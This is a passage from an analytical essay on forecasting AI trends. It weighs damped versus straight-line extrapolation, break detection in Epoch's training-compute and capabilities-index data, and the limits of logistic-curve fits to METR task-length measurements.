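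Paul Goodwin doubted that one theory could unify forecasting, and thought the 28 guidelines were too varied to be described well as "conservative". He also asked whether the rule holds for intervals and probabilities, and Green and colleagues agreed that this needed research. Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth raised the problem of rare events, which can badly harm people who rely on forecasts that leave them out. Green and colleagues replied that forecasters should include every factor known to be important and report intervals as well as expected values. Their reply is reasonable, but a low average error over the competitions' thousands of ordinary series still gives little information about how a method performs in the unusual case where very fast growth continues.

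Gardner, a proponent of damping, had reservations about three of the four trend guidelines. He agreed that forecasters should damp unstable series, but he would use the fitted φ to set the amount. He questioned the guideline on trends that conflict with causes because he doubted that forecasters can recognise a change in causes as it happens. He thought the guideline on short records was too cautious. In his work for airlines, a merger or a new policy on frequent-flyer miles often left him with less relevant history than the period he had to forecast, but he still had strong reasons to expect growth throughout that period. An AI forecaster who has discarded the data from before a breakpoint is in a similar position.

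Gardner's third doubt was about the advice to pull a short-term trend back towards the long-term one. He knew of no evidence for it, and pointed out that every lasting change begins as a short-term departure. A forecaster who follows the advice will forecast too much when a product's growth phase ends. Green and colleagues conceded the lack of evidence but argued that a long record contains more knowledge than a short one. Strictly, the advice applies only when the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions, whereas AI trends have mostly changed speed. If a forecaster extended it to speed, they would respond to a slowdown in compute growth by forecasting faster growth than the recent pace, whereas ordinary damping would forecast slower growth.

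Gardner still recommended running the damped trend first, but warned that it may forecast too little for strongly trending series. He cited Steven Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes*, which reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Most of the forecasts were too high, and those that assumed accelerating growth had the largest errors. This evidence is closer to AI in subject than M4's is, but many of the new products in those forecasts never took off, whereas the AI series have already grown for years.

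Armstrong and colleagues make an exception for long, steady trends with well-understood causes that are likely to persist. Their example is Moore's law, which they describe as the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century, and they argued that forecasting a slowdown without strong evidence of a change in its causes would not be conservative. AI forecasters can appeal to the same exception, but their record is much shorter, and they must show that the causes of growth will last through the forecast period.

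## Where steady trends beat damping

Armstrong and colleagues made an exception to damping for long, steady trends with well-understood causes, and some evidence supports it. In a large test on counts of telephone circuits, a constant drift was clearly more accurate than a damped trend. Researchers have also found that straight lines on a logarithmic scale predict the costs of many technologies fairly well for about a decade, but they compared them with other cost laws and expert opinion, not with damped trends.

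### The telephone circuits

Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998), in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, tested several methods on 261 monthly series, each 71 months long. Each series gives the number of telephone circuits of one type in service in one locality of a US state. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, re-analysed the series and found that about two thirds decline steadily. In roughly a quarter, the trend reverses abruptly near the start, typically from growth to decline. The other 25 or so have sudden jumps or other breaks.

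Fildes and colleagues forecast each series up to 18 months ahead from five origins, whereas most M competitions used one. The most accurate method was the robust trend, which Grambsch and Stahel published in 1990. It is a drift forecast that uses the median past step instead of the average, with some further adjustments. If the number of circuits in a locality changes by −4, −5, −4, +30, −5, −4 and −5 over seven months, the average change is +0.4, so an ordinary drift forecast predicts a slight rise. The median change is −4, so the robust trend predicts that the decline will continue.

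On the telephone data, the robust trend's forecasts eighteen months ahead were off by 11.8% on average, compared with 15.1% for Holt's undamped method and 19.0% for the damped trend. Damping a straight-line trend raised its error by about a quarter, whereas in the M competitions damping reduced error. But when Fildes and colleagues ran the robust trend on the 1,001 M1 series, it was less accurate than damped smoothing and even smoothing with no trend. A constant drift did well on the telephone data because those series are much more alike than M1's, and most kept declining.

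### What better fitting changed

The poor result for damping was surprising enough that Armstrong called for a replication. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz refitted the smoothing methods in three steps. They first searched more thoroughly for the best parameters. Then they dropped the data from before an early reversal in the series. Finally, they chose parameters that minimised the average absolute error instead of the average squared error, so that outliers had less influence. The table gives the average percentage error 18 months ahead.

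| Method | 1998 result | Refitted | Trimmed as well | Fitted to absolute errors as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trend | 11.8 | – | – | – |
| Damped trend | 19.0 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Holt, undamped | 15.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Smoothed level with constant drift | – | 13.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Theta | – | 16.3 | 14.1 | 14.3 |

Most of the damped trend's improvement came from the parameter search. Gardner's own 1983 software, which tries only a coarse grid of values, had given errors about as large as the 1998 errors. With better fitting, the damped trend beat Holt's method, as it had in the M competitions, but constant drift still beat both. Over all forecasts from 1 to 18 months ahead, the average error was 6.19% for the robust trend, 6.23% for the smoothed level with drift, and 6.84% for the damped trend.

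The last two rows of the table are the cleanest test of shrinking a steady trend. Both methods use a constant drift, but Theta halves the fitted slope instead of estimating the drift. Theta's error is about a fifth higher in the final column.

Trimming reduced the damped trend's error by a little over one percentage point. The damped trend beat Holt's method by about as much on the trimmed data, but by less than half a point on the untrimmed data. An early reversal makes the trend look unreliable, so the fitting procedure sets a low φ, which damps a decline that in fact continues. Trimming reduced the error of Holt's method by only 0.3 points, perhaps because that method has no φ. Only about a quarter of the series had an early reversal, so the damped trend's error on those series must have fallen by four or five points on average.

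A forecaster at the time might not have gained as much from trimming, because Gardner and Diaz-Saiz devised their rule after plotting the series and knew that experts expected the number of circuits to fall. The rule used only the first 23 months, before any forecast began. If the slope changed from positive to negative between the first 12 months and the next 11, the fit started at the highest value in that stretch. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz called the procedure ad hoc and doubted that anyone could turn it into a general automatic rule. Someone forecasting AI trends who drops early data has to decide that a break is real without seeing decades of similar cases.

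### Rival laws for technology costs

The telephone series cover six years and change modestly. Technology costs are closer to AI series, because many have fallen exponentially for decades. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) hindcast the cost per unit of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. The records were 10 to 39 years long, with costs adjusted for inflation.

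They compared six formulas. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Forecasting with it means extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes, and in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. The other four used annual production, total production with a one-year lag, or a combination of two variables.

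Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula to the data up to each possible forecast origin, forecast the later years and recorded the log errors. They discarded the formula that combined time with total production because it fitted the past well but forecast badly. The other five performed similarly over 37,745 forecast errors. The square root of the log error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 for each additional year ahead. At the midpoints of both ranges, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.24 after five years and 1.55 after ten. Errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

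Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of nearly every technology grew roughly exponentially. If production to date doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost also falls by 20% every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a later test in which the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so Wright's law usually fails when a straight-line forecast does.

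If production grew faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of production growth changing pace to say which law is right. A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to predict production, which can introduce another error.

### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a straight-line forecast is likely to be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant step plus a random shock. They made ordinary drift forecasts of it, with the drift averaged over the last m yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, then for a forecast h years ahead:

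mean squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, and both K and the error are in natural logarithms. The term h comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term h²/m comes from estimating the drift from only m changes, because any mistake in that estimate repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon h equals m, the length of the fit window in years, and the drift term is larger at longer horizons. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes, the squared error measured in units of that estimate is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

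Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. With m set to 5, they made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with distance in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The researchers explained the gap by letting part of each shock, θ, carry over into the next year's change:

mean squared error = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

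A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors at nearly all distances, but it was chosen to do so, which makes the value less certain than the match suggests. Estimating θ from the individual series gave an average of only about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. The higher value may partly make up for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift.

Longer fit windows gave better forecasts. As Farmer and Lafond raised the window length m from 4 to 16, the errors fell roughly as expected if each technology's drift were constant. Old data helped on average in the technology series but made forecasts worse in some of the telephone series, probably because the telephone series had clear reversals of direction. Some of the technology series had breaks too, but Farmer and Lafond judged them neither large nor common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

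### An error band for an AI-like price

Suppose the price of a fixed level of AI ability is $10 per million tokens and has fallen to a fifth of its value each year for five years. The straight-line forecast for three years ahead is 8 cents. The drift is −1.61 a year in natural logarithms. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks, so we can estimate K from the rate of improvement. Their fitted line gives K as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, or 1.24 here.

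With h = 3 and m = 5, h + h²/m is 4.8. If the shocks are independent, the standard error is 1.24 × √4.8 = 2.7, or a factor of about 15 in either direction. With θ = 0.63, the 4.8 rises to 7.4 and the standard error to 3.4, or a factor of about 29. Using the larger standard error, the price should have about a two-thirds chance of being between 0.3 cents and $2.30, and roughly a 1 in 13 chance of not having fallen at all.

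This band depends heavily on K, and the example lies well outside the data, in which the fastest-improving technology was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a little over half each year. For the five fastest technologies, K ranged from about half the yearly rate of improvement (transistors) to almost equal to it (DNA sequencing). If the ratio for an AI price matched that of transistors, the band would shrink to between 1 and 65 cents. A damped forecast with φ = 0.8 would be 43 cents, which lies inside both bands, so a single price three years later would be weak evidence of whether damping had been a good idea.

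The formula also suits some AI series better than others. Farmer and Lafond tested it on costs, and their early work on production suggested that production departs from exponential growth more systematically. The price of AI is a cost per unit, but training compute is an amount used and so has more in common with production. The hindcasts therefore give weaker support for extending training compute in a straight line.

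### When the straight line is too cautious

Straight-line forecasts of energy costs have recently predicted too little change, an error that damping would make worse. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, used four statistical models based on either Moore's or Wright's law to forecast the costs of six energy technologies from past starting dates. They compared these forecasts, and those that experts had given in earlier surveys, with actual costs in 2019. Each forecast was a range of probable costs, at most ten years ahead.

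The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give.

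Both approaches still underestimated progress in five of the six technologies. Damping the models' forecasts would have slowed the predicted fall in cost and made most of the forecasts less accurate. Meng and colleagues attribute the underestimates to changes across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. The same forces lowered several costs at once, so the six results are not independent. The researchers also warned against generalising from so few cases. The results are only a counterexample to the idea that technology forecasts are nearly always too optimistic.

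### Failed forecasts and missing technologies

That idea owes much to Steven Schnaars, who reviewed published forecasts and found mostly overestimates. Gardner quotes his advice to "cut or damp any trend estimates" and not to be swayed by a sophisticated method or forecaster. More recently, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* similarly found that predictions of breakthroughs published in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* did poorly.

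Schnaars and the cost researchers may both be right, because he studied forecasts, including those for products that later failed, while they studied technologies with long records. The forecasters he studied could also predict faster growth than any in the past data, whereas a hindcast of Moore's law only continues the past rate.

The cost researchers' lists may suffer from survivorship bias because they can leave out technologies that stalled. Suppose 100 technologies all improve at the same rate for five years, after which 20 stall and drop out of the records. In a hindcast on the 80 survivors, straight-line extrapolation would appear unbiased. But a forecaster who extended all 100 lines in year five would overestimate the average later improvement, measured in logarithms, by a quarter.

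Both studies selected technologies in a way that could produce this effect. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and production, so a technology abandoned after four years could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond drew mostly on the same database and dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because these showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. The 13 include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, as well as crude oil, petrol and maize.

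When Farmer and Lafond dropped those 13 series, they removed cases in which damping should do well. If a cost has no real trend and the yearly shocks are independent, a drift estimated from five changes is pure noise, and adding it to a no-change forecast doubles the mean squared error five years ahead. The exclusion matters less for the error formula, which does not depend on the size of the drift and could hold for trendless costs too. Nagy and colleagues did not require improvement, and cane sugar, one of the 13, was among the easiest series to forecast in their data.

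Even among the 53 technologies that passed the filter, Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than the straight lines predicted, though they had fewer data at that range. They found no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample, but this can't reveal survivorship bias because every half consists of survivors. The bias in a complete sample would probably be larger, though nobody can say by how much without records of the missing technologies.

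This weakens the case for extrapolating AI trends in a straight line most where the record is shortest. Training compute has a long enough history to compare with the technologies in these databases. Prices for a fixed level of language-model ability go back less than ten years, which is too short to meet Nagy and colleagues' minimum, so their hindcasts don't show how many equally young trends soon ended.

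## How breakpoints are found, and what fitting by era costs

A forecaster who drops early data has to decide where the old trend ended. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz used an ad hoc rule for the telephone series. Statisticians also have general procedures for finding breaks, and AI researchers have applied them to training compute and to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They found that growth in compute slowed and growth in the ECI sped up, but the growth rate after each break is much less certain than the headline figures suggest.

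### Testing for a break

To test for a break, a forecaster first fits one straight line to the whole record, using a logarithmic scale for compute, and adds up the squared distances of the points from the line. The forecaster then splits the record at a candidate date, fits a line to each part and adds up the squared distances again. The break is a kink if the two lines have to meet at the split, or a jump if the second line can start at a different height. After trying every candidate date, the forecaster keeps the one with the smallest total.

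Two lines never fit worse than one, so the comparison needs a penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one:

BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of points, S is the sum of squared distances and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower BIC is better. A single line has two parameters, its height and slope, while a line with a kink has four because it adds a second slope and the date of the kink. With 17 points, the two extra parameters add 5.7 to the BIC, so the kink has to reduce S by at least 28% to get a lower BIC than the single line.

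Forecasters also usually require a minimum number of points in each segment, because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. They usually resample too, drawing points from the record at random, with repeats, and rerunning the whole test, often a thousand times or more. If the best date moves by years from one resample to the next, the data do not determine it.

A long record may contain several breaks. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, present an efficient way to find the best set of dates. A series of 100 observations has 156,849 possible placements of three breaks but only 5,050 possible segments, so fitting each segment once and then searching for the best combination saves work. The paper also covers confidence intervals for the dates and ways to estimate the number of breaks. The method suits jumps better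 than kinks, where the slope changes but the two lines still meet. Estima, an econometrics software company, notes in its documentation that the method can't handle kinks in a trend.

### The 2018 slowdown in training compute

In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether the growth rate of training compute had changed since 2010. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released, and it required at least ten models in each segment. The last column of the table extends each growth rate for five years.

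| Frontier models included | Fit | BIC | Break | Latest growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | One line | 239.3 | – | 5.26 times | 4,000 times |
| All | Kink | 201.4 | January 2018 | 3.33 | 410 |
| All | Jump | 195.1 | June 2018 | 4.35 | 1,600 |
| Without two AlphaGo models | One line | 222.4 | – | 5.30 | 4,200 |
| Without two AlphaGo models | Kink | 201.5 | January 2018 | 4.17 | 1,300 |
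| Without two AlphaGo models | Jump | 203.2 | August 2018 | 4.82 | 2,600 |

Two segments fit much better than one in all 1,000 resamples. They also fit better in nearly every resample when Epoch varied its definition from the top 5 to the top 20 models. This is strong evidence that a single line fits the record poorly. The growth rate after the break is far less certain, and the five-year forecasts in the table differ by a factor of ten.

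Much of that spread comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go. Most of their training compute went into simulating games, and they used far more of it than other models of their time. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Without them, the kinked fit gives later growth of 4.2 times a year instead of 3.3, and its BIC advantage over the single line falls from 38 to 21. (BIC values are comparable only within the same set of models.)

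Epoch also checked each fit by leaving out a tenth of the data at a time and predicting it from the rest. Without the AlphaGo models, adding a kink reduced the squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and adding a jump raised it to 0.54. Two segments therefore described the past much better but were hardly better at predicting models left out of the fit. This test was also easier than forecasting, because the fits could use later models to predict earlier ones.

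Epoch found no robust break for the wider group of notable models, which includes highly cited and widely used models of any size. The single line had a lower BIC than the kinked one, which was preferred in only 42% of resamples. The resampled break dates ranged from 2013 to 2023, and the range for growth after the break was 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. Such implausible rates can arise when the last segment is short, even if it contains ten models.

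Epoch concluded that frontier compute had recently grown about fourfold a year, and suggested 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline for both groups. The slowdown began around the time OpenAI published a much steeper trend line. Epoch tentatively attributed it to the size of training runs. Early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale them up quickly, but runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

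### What discarding old data costs

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that even a forecaster who knows the date of a break may do better by keeping some of the data from before it. Old data bias the estimated slope towards the old trend, but discarding them makes the estimate noisier because fewer points remain. Old data help most when the break is small, few observations have accumulated since, and the series was less noisy before the break than after it.

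Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, work out the trade-off for a drift forecast. If the forecaster averages the last v yearly changes, then:

mean squared error of the growth rate = (p × d)² + σ² ÷ v

Here p is the share of those changes that come from before the break, d is the size of the break and σ is the typical random deviation in a single year, all in logarithms.

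Suppose compute grew fivefold a year for eight years and then more slowly for four, and that each year's growth typically differed from the trend by a factor of 1.6. The table shows how far off a five-year forecast would typically be because of error in the growth rate alone.

| Yearly changes used | Growth slowed to fourfold | Growth slowed to twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 since the break | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 3.2 |
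| 4 since the break, 4 before | 2.7 | 11 |
| 4 since the break, 8 before | 2.7 | 23 |

Using all the data is slightly better than discarding the old part when the slowdown is mild, but far worse when it is severe. If these were the only two possibilities and seemed equally likely, the forecaster should fit only the last four years.

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the break's date and size. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 to 200 observations and tried a method that estimates how much old data to keep. Its errors were generally a little larger than those from using only the data after the estimated break, because it relied on poor estimates. When a large break came after 75 of 100 observations, the estimated date averaged observation 62. Small breaks were even harder to find, and forecasts that didn't try to date them often did better. Most AI series are much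 shorter than the simulated ones.

Forecasters can avoid choosing a break date by averaging over fit windows. In the severe case above, fitting the last four years gives growth of 2 times a year, and fitting all twelve gives 3.7. A forecaster who fits the last four years, the last five and so on up to twelve, then averages the nine results on a logarithmic scale, gets 3.0. This is closer to the true rate than the twelve-year fit, but still well above it. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, propose a related compromise that keeps every observation but weights each interval between breaks separately.

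In Pesaran and Pick's simulations, averaging forecasts from different data windows beat estimating the break date and using only later data, except when the break was as large as a typical random shock. They then forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indexes. Averaging reduced the typical error by about 3% compared with post-break forecasts, but using the whole record reduced it by almost the same amount, so most of the gain came from not discarding the data before estimated breaks. Weekly returns have almost no steady trend, though, so this result is weak evidence about series as steep as those in AI.

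### The 2024 acceleration in the ECI

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in the other direction. Epoch took the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted a kink at each of 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. The best fit put the kink at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

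Epoch describes this as a 90% acceleration, though the ratio of the two slopes is 1.85. Its 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the kink. Adding the kink lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, a much smaller improvement than in the compute test. The fit with the kink had the lower BIC in about 80% of resamples.

The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it. Epoch's table contains only six records from before April 2024. Four date from December 2021 to March 2022, when the top score rose by almost 15 points. The other two are GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, which scored less than a point higher. The early slope therefore averages a steep climb and a near standstill. The early scores are also imprecise, with a range of 82 to 110 for the oldest record, DeepMind's Gopher. Epoch says that excluding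 models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which produce many intermediate steps before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the end of the interval for the break date. The mismatch could arise because the fit assumes that the two lines meet. If scores jumped by about 3 points in September and then rose at the faster rate, the later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one in April.

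Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fits this explanation. It compares eight kinds of curve by how well each, fitted to early data, predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's task length and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the most accurate overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, based on a machine-learning coding test called WeirdML, a single line did best, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

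Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch could not estimate the growth rate precisely. A forecaster who believes in a break would extrapolate the new pace as a constant, whereas one who believes in smooth acceleration would expect the pace to keep rising.

### How soon a test could detect a change

Epoch's first analysis used data from up to 20 months after the break it found. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) simulated benchmark scores in which progress sped up at a known date, to see how much sooner a test might detect the change. It fitted a line with one kink to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

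With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Larger accelerations made little difference to the delay, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection may take longer on real data than in these simulations. The ECI gained 17 records in four years, or about one every three months, so a forecaster working only from records might have to judge the new slope from a single point.

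The test detected accelerations early but also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, Ho and colleagues still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one tested period in five contained a real acceleration and the test caught every one, only about two in five of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

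The same method also detected a break in real scores, in April 2024. The pace had risen 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold, so a forecaster who followed that rule strictly would have missed the break.

### Changes that look like breaks

The more dates a researcher tries, the more likely random noise is to look like a break at one of them. An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher fixed the date in advance, so it is too lenient when the researcher chose it by looking at the data. In the compute data for all notable models, a chi-squared test favoured a kink over a single line with a p-value of about 0.01, which many researchers would call significant, but the BIC favoured the single line. Splitting models by type has a similar weakness. Nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models, and Epoch notes that developers changed several other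 things in the same few months.

A change in the sample can also produce a break. Among the ten largest language models at each date, training compute growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020. Epoch AI attributes the earlier, faster growth to language models starting small and catching up with the largest models of other kinds. The slowdown in that series was real, but it didn't mean that growth in frontier training compute had slowed in 2020. The definition of a frontier model also affects the estimated growth rate. Under Epoch's earlier definition, the same database gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010 instead of 5.3.

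Composite indexes add another difficulty because their past values can change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 update that moved the ECI to a new statistical model. Anyone who relies on the April 2024 break would have to re-estimate it on the new scores. The estimated trend also depends on which AI models are included. According to Globaia's summary of a METR assessment from the same month, METR's figure for the recent benchmark trend at Anthropic was higher than the company's own, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

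Series that contain only record-setting results give extra weight to busy periods, so more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch checked for this by repeating its 2026 analysis with a value for every day and, separately, with only the main numbered models from three companies, and its broad conclusions held.

The worst mistake is to treat each new model as the start of an era. GPT-5 set an ECI record of 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro reached 150.3 two months later. Restarting the trend at GPT-5 would have given growth of 2 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 154.0 in November, and restarting at GPT-5 Pro would have given 32 points a year. Each score has a margin of error of a few points, which is enough to produce differences of this size without any change in the underlying pace.

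### The next break

A break test estimates the current growth rate but doesn't show how long it will last. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the period they forecast, which is only one step ahead. They note that if a break could occur, the best forecast would have to account for the possible growth rates after it. A forecaster who extends the latest segment's growth rate for five years makes the same assumption over a much longer period.

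Damping relaxes this assumption, and it can start from the slope found by a break test. If compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since its last break, continuing at that rate gives about 1,300-fold growth over five years, while a damped trend with φ = 0.9 gives about 200-fold. Allowing for the next break changes the forecast here by a factor of 6.6, compared with 3.2 for accounting for the 2018 break.

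Past breaks are of little use in choosing the damping parameter φ. Epoch's preferred fits have one break in 14 years of frontier compute data and one in four years of ECI data. The ECI break was also an acceleration, which a damped trend does not allow for.

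## Why logistic curves mislead before the inflection point

Damping allows for a slowdown at an unknown date. Forecasters can instead fit a curve with a slowdown built in, usually a logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. With noisy data, they can seldom locate the ceiling until the series is about halfway there, and AI forecasters want to know it much earlier. In February 2026, three researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's task-length data and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. By March, METR had measured a model's task length at about three times the ceiling their curve implied.

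### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

The logistic formula is:

value at time t = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, a is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when the value is half of M. Well before t₀, the curve nearly matches the exponential M × e^(a × (t − t₀)). When the series has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the logistic value is exactly (1 − f) times the exponential one. At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is 5% below the exponential, and its growth rate has fallen 5% from its early value. The inflection point is still 4.2 doubling times away, measured at the early growth rate.

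Suppose a series starts at about 0.5 and at first doubles every period. The table shows its values with a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 and no ceiling.

| Period | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 3.98 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.41 | 7.94 | 8 |
| 7 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 9 | 56 | 113 | 128 |
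| 11 | 84 | 339 | 512 |
| 13 | 95 | 672 | 2,048 |

After five periods, the two logistic curves differ by 7%. A forecaster with only the values from those five periods, each accurate to within 10%, could not tell which ceiling was right or whether there was one. Eight periods later, the highest forecast is more than 20 times the lowest.

The estimated date of the inflection point varies less than the estimated ceiling. It falls at period 8.6 with the lower ceiling and period 12.0 with the higher one, so a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by only 3.3 early doubling times, or about 13 months for a series that initially doubles every four months.

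A trend can fit a straight line well on a logarithmic scale and still be near its ceiling. For example, if seven values come from a perfect logistic curve, spaced one early doubling time apart and ending at the inflection point, the best straight line through their logarithms comes within 17% of every value. Its R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.994. METR's main paper on task length, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports an R² of at least 0.96 for its exponential trend, a fit that data from a logistic curve at its inflection point could easily match.

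METR's measurements are also much noisier than the 10% in the example. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that uncertainty about which tasks to include often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. Because all models attempt the same tasks, part of that error is common to them and doesn't bend the trend. Other errors do, such as a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' task lengths by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. A logistic curve that had reached a fifth of its ceiling would also be 20% below the exponential.

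### Growth curves in other fields

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 curves to noisy logistic data simulated under many conditions and measured how far the fitted ceilings were from the true ones. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. AI task-length data are not that accurate, and nobody knows what share of the curve they cover. The simulated data also followed a logistic curve by construction, so the rule doesn't account for the risk that a real series has some other shape.

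Theodore Modis fitted, by his own estimate, 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to real data. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he warns that the fitted ceiling is generally too low and that noise worsens this bias. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points heavily. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He considered this bad luck within the expected margin of error.

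Modis also says forecasters need a reason to expect a logistic curve, such as something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. An epidemic qualifies because infections produce more infections until few people are left to infect. It is hard to say what the limited resource would be for the length of task an AI agent can complete.

Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, fitted 17 growth curves to 25 series on telephone penetration in 15 countries. They fitted the curves to 20 years of each series and forecast the last 10 or 11. The simple logistic, the local logistic and the Gompertz curve (an S-curve with an earlier inflection point than the logistic) were significantly more accurate than more complicated curves such as the extended logistic. In the M competitions, too, more complex methods did not necessarily forecast better.

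These results rank growth curves against one another, so they don't show whether a logistic beats a straight line or a damped trend. Telephone forecasters could also judge more easily than AI forecasters whether a fitted ceiling was plausible, because a country needs only so many telephones per person.

Meade's review *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development* (1984) cast doubt on the value of long-term forecasts from growth curves. In *Technological Forecasting*, which used simulated data, Meade and Islam (1998) divided 29 models into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. They found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, so they combined forecasts from several models.

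### The logistic fit to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a single logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025. They say that METR also fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The current version of METR's paper gives no such date. In it, METR writes that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come.

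Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, had a task length of about 110 minutes. If the curve passes close to o3, its ceiling is roughly 220 minutes.

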